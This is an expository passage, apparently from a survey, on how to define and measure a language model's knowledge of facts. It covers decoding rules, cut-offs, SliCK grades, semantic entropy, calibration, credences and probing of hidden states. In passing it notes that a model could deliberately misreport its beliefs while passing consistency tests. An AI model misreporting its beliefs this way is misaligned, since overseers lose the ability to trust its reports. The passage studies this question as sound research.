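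Many benchmarks already grade models on one greedy answer per question. Zhang and colleagues list LiveBench, WildBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard as examples. *EVALOOOP* (2025), which tests how many rounds of writing and summarizing code a model can sustain, adopted greedy decoding because it is reproducible, after finding almost the same average with sampling (6.38 rounds against 6.37).

The two methods can have similar averages and still disagree about particular questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting one question right and a 40% chance on another, and each has only one wrong answer. Greedy decoding gets the first right and the second wrong, so both methods average 50%. The averages can also differ. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the small Llama model scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and averaged 29.0% over fifty samples.

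### Choosing from a list and answering freely

Some benchmarks let a model write any answer, and others make it choose from a list. In a forced choice, the software can compare the probabilities of the listed options and pick the most probable one, even if the model would almost never have written any of them. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) used two methods without random draws. In one, the model produced a letter or digit under greedy decoding. The other chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, so that longer options weren't penalized.

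Scoring the listed strings brings back the problem of wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub", which isn't listed, takes much of the probability, so a bad option such as "puddle" can score highest. Similarly, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scored "Canada" higher when the other option was "U.S. of A." It would be strange to conclude that the model knew the answer only in the first case.

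Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that this competition cannot change which answer is most likely when the probability left for unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, unlisted strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45.

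Showing the answer options in the prompt usually leaves too little probability outside them for competition between wordings to change the model's answer. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have changed the answers of instruction-tuned models on at most 5% of questions. But two models without instruction tuning were most accurate when the prompt left the options out.

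Showing the options also changes what the test measures. A person may recognize a name in a list without being able to recall it, and can sometimes eliminate the other options. Anyone who claims that a model's top answer is right should therefore specify whether the model chose from a list.

### Close calls, habits and rewordings

Suppose two models each choose between R and a single wrong answer. One gives R 51% of the time and the other 49%. On this view, the first knows the answer and the second doesn't, although a user would hardly notice the difference. Estimating each model's rate to within one percentage point would take about 10,000 runs. A majority vote over 101 runs of the first model would pick the wrong answer 42% of the time. If a test used greedy decoding, as some tests of unlearning do, a developer could lower the rate from 51% to 49% and report that the model had lost the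 fact.

A defender could fairly reply that every vague concept has close cases, and that some people are tall even though nobody can say exactly where tallness begins. But on this view, whether a model knows R also depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. A model that gives R 30% of the time knows R if the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, but not if it all goes to one.

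Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* how common the first pattern can be. They analyzed 256 answers from a very small Llama model to each of 500 competition math problems. The model's most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20%. So according to this view, the model knows the answer to a quarter of the problems even though it gives that answer no more than half the time.

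Mistakes can also concentrate on one answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without written reasoning, keeping the weights fixed, and found that reasoning made the wrong answers more concentrated in all ten comparisons. A model can give the same wrong answer on every sample, so agreement between samples doesn't guarantee that the most common answer is right.

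A model's bias toward a particular answer can make that answer the most likely one, regardless of what the model has computed about the question. Suppose a question has options A and B, B is correct, and the content of the question gives A a logit of 0 and B a logit of 1. B would then have a probability of 0.73. If a bias toward A adds 2 to its logit, A has a probability of 0.73 instead. A model trained to answer YES to every question would be an extreme case.

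Holtzman and colleagues' results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, show such habits. When they scored the answers without showing the models the passage or question, two sizes of GPT-3 got 62.2% right and two got 37.8%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if two of the models always answered yes and the other two always answered no. With the passage and question included, the smallest model got 58.5%, which is lower than the 62.2% it could have got by always giving the more common answer.

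To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability by its probability after a bare lead-in such as "the answer is:". In the example with A and B, this cancels the preference for A, so B scores higher. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of elementary science questions and lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the number of facts it "knew" depended heavily on the scoring method. Researchers can also present the options in several orders to check whether the model keeps favoring the first position when the right answer is elsewhere.

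Rewording the question can change the top answer too, as when a model switches from Berlin to Hamburg, and so can asking it in another language. Aijaz and colleagues wrote separate Arabic and English questions for each fact and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's samples (normally eight) were right. One mid-sized model knew 6.5% of the facts in Arabic and 10.0% in English, so it knew at least 3.5% only in English.

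A defender of the view could accept this and say that knowledge belongs to the whole sampling policy, which includes the prompt. But people who ask whether a model knows how to make a pathogen are asking about more than one wording of the prompt. To answer them, the defender would need to specify a range of prompts and for how many of them the most likely answer must be correct.

### Using a cut-off instead

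An obvious fix is to require the right answer in more than some share *t* of samples. Researchers have chosen quite different cut-offs. Besides "known", Aijaz and colleagues label a fact "weak" if at least 25% of the answers are right and "unknown" if fewer are. *BeHonest* (2024), a test of honesty, counts a fact as known if the greedy answer is right. If it isn't, the test draws twenty more samples and counts the fact as potentially known if more than 25% are right.

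The cut-off *t* could be based on how often a model would be right by guessing. On a four-option question, a model with no information is right 25% of the time, so a cut-off of 25% requires almost no information. When the model answers freely, there may be thousands of possible answers, and giving the right one 25% of the time is strong evidence that it has learned something. This justifies different cut-offs for different formats, but beating the guessing rate only shows that a model has some information, which is less than knowing the answer.

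A cut-off of one half has a natural meaning, because an answer that appears in more than half the samples must be the most common one, but this doesn't explain why knowledge should begin there.

The cost of mistakes could also set *t*. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and no answer is worth 0, relying on a single sample is worthwhile when the chance *s* that it is right satisfies

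$$s - (1 - s)c > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, the cut-off for answering is a 0.5 probability of being correct. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the cut-off is 0.75. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the prompt includes a threshold and an instruction to answer only if the model's probability of being correct is higher. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to use an answer. As a definition of knowledge, it would mean that the same model can know a drug dose for a pub quiz but not for a prescription. Some philosophers accept that what a person knows can depend on the stakes, but applying this to models would make "the model knows" partly a claim about what is at stake for the user.

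The choice of *t* would matter little if, for nearly every question, models were right either almost always or almost never. Zhang and colleagues found nearly this pattern on GSM8K, but on harder benchmarks the chances of a right answer were spread widely between 0 and 1. Small samples also make the labels less reliable. With eight samples, a fact that a model gets right exactly half the time has about a one in seven chance of being labeled "known". When Aijaz and colleagues drew new samples for about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the "unknown" labels and 93.3% of the "known" labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the "weak" ones did. It is best to treat a cut-off as a reporting convention and state it along with the number of samples.

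### Verdicts on the four models

All the answers in the table of four models are single tokens without alternative wordings, so the three readings agree.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | Knows | Does not know | Tie | Does not know |
| Forced choice of R, W1, W2 or W3 | Knows | Does not know | Tie | Unclear |
| R in more than 25% of samples | Knows | Knows | Does not know | Does not know |
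| R in at least 75% of samples | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |

Model 1 knows the answer unless the cut-off is high, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 gets it past a cut-off of 75% too. Model 3 has no single most likely answer, but it would count as knowing the answer on the greedy reading if greedy decoding happened to break the tie in favor of R.

Model 4's top answer is "I do not know", so on this view it does not know the answer. A forced choice would compare the tiny probabilities that the table rounds to zero, and R's might well be the highest. The view also implies that Model 4 comes to know the answer when the prompt includes demonstrations, even though these are all about other questions.

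Under this view, Model 2 counts the same as a model that never gives R, even though it gives R 35% of the time, which is more often than guessing would. A model's less frequent answers can carry a lot of information. *Forty Questions* (2026) tried to identify language models from forty of their one-word answers. It succeeded 92% of the time using each model's full distribution of answers, but only 76% using just the most frequent ones.

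## Knowledge as the whole distribution of answers

Treating knowledge as a matter of degree avoids drawing a sharp line between a model that gives the right answer 49% of the time and one that gives it 51%. In the simplest version, the degree to which a model knows that the answer is R is the total probability it gives to all wordings of R. Model 1 knows it to degree 0.55, Model 2 to degree 0.35 and Model 3 to degree 0.25. A fuller version also includes how the remaining probability is distributed, since a model that gives one wrong answer 65% of the time differs from one that spreads the same 65% over fifty wrong answers.

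In ordinary English, we don't say that someone knows to degree 0.35 that Elizabeth I died in 1603. But we do say that people know a city or a subject more or less well, and a defender of the view could say that the degrees measure how well a model has learned a fact. The defender would still have to explain why Model 3, which is only guessing, gets 0.25 instead of 0.

### Right answers among many draws

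One way to look beyond the most likely answer is to draw several answers and check whether the right one is among them. If a single draw is right with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Separate runs of the same prompt are independent, so *k* draws are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| | One draw | Three draws | Ten draws |
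|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.55 | 0.909 | 0.9997 |
| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.725 | 0.987 |
| Model 3 | 0.25 | 0.578 | 0.944 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one draw, Model 1 is more than twice as likely as Model 3 to produce R. With ten draws, both almost always do. Given enough draws, any model that gives R some probability will eventually produce it. So finding the right answer somewhere in the samples is no evidence of knowledge unless we also know how often guessing would have put it there. (The same caution applies to leak@k, a measure of whether supposedly unlearned information appears in any of *k* samples.)

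The formula only works for one question at a time. If a model always gets half of a set of questions right and never gets the other half, its average *p* is 0.5. Applying the formula to that average gives at least one right answer in ten draws on 99.9% of questions, but the true figure is 50%.

Exam designers have a standard correction for guessing. Suppose that a student knows a share *d* of the answers and guesses the rest, and that a share *g* of the guesses are right. The student's score is then *p* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*, which gives

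$$d = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

With four options, *g* is 0.25. After the correction, Model 1 scores 0.40, Model 2 scores 0.13 and Model 3 scores 0. Model 4 would get −0.33, because the formula assumes that the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A system that had no information and always declined to answer would never be right, so the fair baseline for Model 4 is 0.

The same correction for *k* draws is 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *g*))<sup>*k*</sup>. With ten draws, Model 3 still scores 0, but Model 2 rises from 0.13 to 0.76. A guess baseline removes the credit for pure guessing, but many draws still make a small advantage over guessing look large, so the corrected score for a single draw is better to report.

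Even that score can mislead on a single question, because Model 2's 0.35 for R could come from a bias toward the second option on the list, if R was listed second. Over many questions with the right answers in random positions, such a bias alone would give the right answer an average probability of 0.25, so a higher average shows that the model has some information. Random error also matters, since it takes about 160 draws to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.35 from 0.25 at the usual 5% significance level.

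When a model answers freely, there are no listed options from which to calculate *g*, but a researcher can estimate it by asking the model the same question about other subjects. If a model answers "rock" for 30% of randomly chosen musicians, answering "rock" 30% of the time for one rock musician is no evidence that it knows anything about that person.

### Grading facts by how often a model gets them right

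In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a grading scheme called SliCK that later researchers have reused. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, which has had only its initial training. They asked it about each fact using ten different sets of four demonstrations, and for each set they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per fact.

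| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column is the best evidence that the grades measure something real. Gekhman and colleagues graded the facts first, then fine-tuned the model on questions about other people, places and works, and tested it again. The grades predicted the later results well.

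However, the scheme has no baseline for guessing. It counts a fact as known to some degree if even one of the 170 answers is right, on the grounds that the model must then have some association with the fact. One of the paper's examples makes this doubtful. When the model was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and its samples included "musician" and "journalist". The right answer is journalist, so the fact counts as WeaklyKnown, but a system that just listed common occupations would eventually have given that answer too. If such a system named the right occupation 2% of the time, it would have a 96% chance of naming it at least once in 160 samples.

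The results for different kinds of question fit this explanation. The model counted as knowing 74% of the answers about what type of music someone plays, but only 47% about where someone was born. There are far fewer kinds of music than birthplaces, and only 3% of the music answers got the top grade, HighlyKnown. Guessing could also affect that grade. For questions about which country something was created in, 71% of the answers were HighlyKnown, and a model that always answered "United States" would get that grade for every American film.

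The Unknown grade may err in the opposite direction, by including facts the model knows. If the model gives no right answers in 170 attempts, that sets only an upper limit on how often it would give one, and its hidden states can favor a right answer that never appears in 1,000 samples. The grading also required exact matches. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found six paraphrases of the right answer and four versions that were either more specific or less specific.

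A fact's grade can also change when a model trains on unrelated facts. In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on Unknown facts. Early in training it answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, but only 55.8% once it had memorized the new facts. If knowledge is just the distribution of answers, the model lost many of its best-known facts by learning other ones. Gekhman and colleagues leave open whether the model forgot those facts or still encoded them but gave wrong answers.

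*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reduced the four grades to three: always right, sometimes right and never right across different prompts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) kept all four and used twenty sets of demonstrations. It graded 46.6% of its facts HighlyKnown, but it included only question types for which more than 30% of the facts received that grade. Training only on HighlyKnown facts seemed to make the model worse at recalling WeaklyKnown ones.

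### Measuring how much the answers disagree

Unlike SliCK, semantic entropy doesn't require the right answers, because it measures only how much a model's answers differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D.

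Their method samples ten answers and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by another language model. It then adds up the probabilities within each cluster *c* and calculates the entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The result is 0 if every answer means the same thing and highest when the probability is spread evenly over many meanings. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each cluster instead of the samples' probabilities and works about as well.

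Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for separating wrong answers from right ones. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. A classifier trained on the models' final hidden states scored 0.687. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, still requires judgment. In one example, the model was rated as uncertain because "1998" and "1 October 1998" were grouped as different answers.

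In the example of the four models, Model 1 has an entropy of 1.11, Model 2 has 1.16, Model 3 has 1.39 and Model 4 has 0. Models 1 and 2 have nearly the same entropy, even though the most likely answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Swapping the probabilities of R and W1 in Model 1 would leave its entropy unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to consistent errors that a model learned from its training data.

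Later researchers have reduced the computation the method needs and extended it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that estimate semantic entropy from hidden states, without drawing ten answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims by drawing 25 texts and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

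*Semantic Energy* (2025) addresses cases where a model is consistent but wrong. Softmax discards some information, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the method uses the logits themselves. When semantic entropy was low, this method separated right from wrong answers better, improving the AUC by more than 13% on average. This is a problem for the view that knowledge is the output distribution, because the logits contain evidence about whether an answer is right that the distribution leaves out.

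### The argument that frequency is degree of belief

It is tempting to read Model 1's 0.55 as its degree of belief, or credence, in R. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They mean a state that, together with preferences, explains what the model does, as a person's confidence that it will rain helps to explain why they take an umbrella. The case for identifying this state with the frequency of an answer can be set out as follows:

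1. At temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, the frequency of an answer depends only on the model's weights and the prompt.
2. This frequency matches the chance that the answer is right.
3. The same degree of confidence appears when the model describes its uncertainty and when it makes decisions that depend on the answer.
4. A quantity that meets these three conditions is a credence.
5. So the frequency of an answer is the model's credence in it.

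The first premise is true, apart from rounding differences, and Keeling and Street suggest using these settings.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the second premise in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled answers at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. A model is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the samples. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence.

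Their explanation is that training can easily correct miscalibration. If a model's most probable answers have a probability of 70% but are right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of all such answers would improve its predictions of the training text. To make this adjustment, the network must estimate how probable each answer is before it starts writing, but it doesn't need to identify which answer is right. Calibration may have failed when models reasoned in writing first because they could not easily predict which answer the reasoning would lead to.

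Keeling and Street objected that nobody could explain why frequencies should reliably reflect credences. Nakkiran and colleagues explain only why frequencies might match accuracy, which is a weaker claim. Calibration is also a property of a whole set of questions. A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day is calibrated in a place where it rains on 30% of days, even without looking at the sky.

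The second premise is much weaker for the chatbots people use. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. The formatting that marks the turns in a chat added another 2.7 points to that error.

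### Models that can describe a distribution but cannot sample from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of getting a distribution out of the same model. Each prompt gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one of five target distributions, such as a fair coin or a choice between A and B with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In the sampling test, the model gave one option in each of 200 separate calls at temperature 1. In the describing test, it had to return either a list of twenty draws or the probabilities themselves in a single call.

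They measured the error as the total variation distance between the resulting distribution *P* and the target *Q*:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

This distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. On the choice between A and B, the model answered A all 200 times, so the distance was ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance averaged 0.52 over the five targets for sampling, but was at most 0.05 on every target for describing. Seven prompt changes meant to improve the sampling, such as taking the model through a sampling algorithm step by step, left the average at 0.43 or above.

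Describing a target that is already in the prompt requires little more than copying it, so a second experiment used 100 questions from Pew surveys of American adults without telling the model the results. The distance from the real results averaged 0.46 when the model answered each question once as each of 100 invented respondents, and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly.

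Neither experiment measured credence directly. A person told to say "A" 70% of the time doesn't become 70% confident of anything, and estimating that 30% of Americans agree with a claim isn't the same as being 30% sure of it. Jang and colleagues also say that their study doesn't cover factual recall.

The tuned version of a small Llama model was worse at sampling than its base version, with an average distance from the targets of 0.34 against 0.19. Yet both could describe the targets, with distances of up to 0.17 for the base model and 0.10 for the tuned one. Tuning had changed how often the model gave each answer without removing the information about the targets. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the sampling distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of tuning.

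How often a model gives an answer can also reflect habits unrelated to belief. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Reif and colleagues mention that models asked to invent a character often choose the name Elara Voss, which did not appear in public records or published text before 2023.

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five could describe the targets to within 0.05, but the sampling distance was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average distance of 0.29, and the size of the problem varied a lot between models.

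### Stated probabilities and decisions

If frequencies are unreliable, a model's credence might instead be the probability it states when asked. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these stated probabilities fit a model's decisions. They gave models descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate one, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

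Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions that hold for a wide class of roughly rational agents whatever their preferences, so they did not have to assume, for example, how bad a missed diagnosis would be. First, the stated probability should account for everything that can be inferred about the patient from the agent's decisions. Suppose a model states 30% for a hundred patients but diagnoses the disease in only twenty of them. If those twenty are sick more often than the other eighty, the model's decisions used information that the stated 30% left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that make more sense for a sick patient.

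They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on all four tasks. The condition about information failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often only slightly. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of who was sick by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for the other three. Nine combinations clearly met the condition about shifting choices, six were inconclusive, and one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

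Meeting both conditions would show only that a model behaves the same way as some roughly rational agent who holds the beliefs the model states. It would not prove that the model itself holds them. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough model could meet both conditions while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Their framework also suggests why answer frequencies would differ from credences even in an agent that had credences. One kind of agent they consider chooses each option with a probability that depends on its expected value and on how noisy the agent's choices are. If such an agent has a credence of *c* in R and 1 − *c* in a single alternative, and values a right answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0, it answers R with probability

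$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(2c - 1)/s)}$$

where *s* is the amount of noise. With a credence of 0.7, the agent answers R 98% of the time if *s* is 0.1 and 60% of the time if *s* is 1. No single value of *s* makes the frequency equal the credence in general. Matching a credence of 0.7 requires an *s* of about 0.47, while matching 0.9 requires about 0.36.

These results mainly weaken the third premise. Jang and colleagues found that a model's frequencies can differ greatly from the distribution it describes, and Yamin and colleagues found that a model's stated probabilities leave out information that its decisions use. Without that premise, Model 1's 0.55 measures how reliably its sampling policy produces R, but not how confident the model is that R is right.

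## Knowledge as internal representation

A model's answers depend on its fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt and the decoding rule, so they are an indirect guide to the information inside it. On another view of knowledge, a model knows that *p* when *p* is true and the model's hidden states represent it as true, whatever the model writes. This view fits representationalist theories of belief and allows for hidden knowledge, which is information that a model has but that its answers don't show.

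A hidden state typically contains thousands of numbers, and researchers can find patterns in them that match many different properties of a text. The view therefore needs a way to tell which patterns count as beliefs.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy. What a researcher decodes from the state is mostly true, at least on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
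2. Coherence. The decoded beliefs are logically consistent, and rewording a sentence does not change them.
3. Uniformity. One method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. Use. The model relies on the state to work out what to write, in the way that it would rely on a belief.

Accuracy is a reasonable requirement even though people have plenty of false beliefs. We credit a system with beliefs partly to explain its successes, and a representation that was mostly wrong would explain few of them. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this standard to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

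A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Such correlations are hard to remove because a test needs statements whose truth is settled, and among those, "true", "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" apply to nearly the same sentences.

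Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd, so a coherent model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to one. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe might pass this test too.

Uniformity has been the hardest standard to meet with simple probes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models on statements about places, medicines and the meanings of words. Common probes did not find a direction for truth that transferred reliably, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

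Some of the statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only two outputs has to class this as true or false, but the hidden states contained a third signal distinct from both. This matters because a model with no information about a fact differs from one that has the fact wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also warn that a probe trained on human labels may learn what people know rather than what the model knows. If a model never came across Bissau in training, labeling "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false gives the probe information about geography that the model doesn't have.

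### Decoding a fact and using it

Suppose a model's final hidden state has just two numbers, *a* and *b*, and *a* is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The vectors for the tokens "True" and "False" both have a zero in the first position, so *a* adds nothing to either logit. A probe that reads only *a* would have an AUC of 1, but reversing the sign of *a* for every statement would not change any of the model's answers.

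Decoding shows that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers usually change the state and see whether the output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

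Many states that probes can read fail this kind of test. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small networks, built like language models, that process sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, even on sequences unlike those in training. But removing the part of the hidden state that the probes relied on had almost no effect on what the networks did. A test with simple English sentences gave the same result.

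Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap inside a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to respond incorrectly when judging factual statements true or false. They then broke up its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a hidden state *h* as a sum of features. Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *d<sub>i</sub>* and a strength *f<sub>i</sub>*, which is zero for most texts. A probe with weights *w* then has a score of about

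$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \, (w \cdot d_i)$$

The size of *w* · *d<sub>i</sub>* measures how sensitive the probe is to feature *i*. The researchers measured how sensitive the model's answer was to the same feature by calculating how much a small change in *f<sub>i</sub>* would alter the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both measures.

Next they deleted features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions had not simply broken it.

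Even the features that mattered to both may not be beliefs. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. A liar who lost the evidence that a statement was true should, if anything, call it "True" more often. The features may instead represent the answer the model is about to give, which would explain the shift toward "False" at least as well as beliefs about the statement would. Herrmann and Levinstein's definition of "use" requires the right kind of effect on the output, and nobody yet has a general test for that.

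*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. During a trial, a defense lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent. The main difference is that acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does.

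This makes behavior part of the test again. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows, without using hidden states, that a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of how highly capable models respond to 16 different prompts about the same case.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge in a way that researchers can measure. (Gekhman also led the study that introduced the SliCK grades.) They start from any method *S* of scoring possible answers to a question *q*. If *A* is the set of right answers and *W* is the set of plausible wrong ones, the degree to which the model knows the answer is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

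$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The term in bold is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages over rewordings of the question, although the experiment used only one wording. An external score may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

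In one example, the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows six answers scored in three ways. For the second score, the model reads the question with a proposed answer and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect".

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
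|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight, which counts as perfect knowledge, even though the model would usually answer "BMW". But *K* measures only the order of the scores. Each score is meant to be the probability that an answer is right, and even the highest is below 0.5.

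The full experiment used about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. The researchers chose these types because the answers are hard to guess, which avoids a weakness of the SliCK grades. For each question they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model judged which were right. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was missing from these answers, so they added it by hand. They had trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answered correctly under greedy decoding.

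The internal score was higher than the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average (for example, a *K* of 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's judgment of a proposed answer, so these models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% when the right answer's computed probability also had to be below 1%. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the model probably produces it less than about 0.3% of the time. The model doesn't know these facts under any definition of knowledge based on its answers.

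Luck is unlikely to explain this result. The questions about marriages had more than 200 different answers each on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. A more serious concern is that the researchers supplied the right answer in these cases, and it might have stood out from the answers the model wrote. Adding a wrong answer by hand, such as the right answer to another question of the same type, would show how often the probe ranks an answer first when the model didn't write it and it is wrong.

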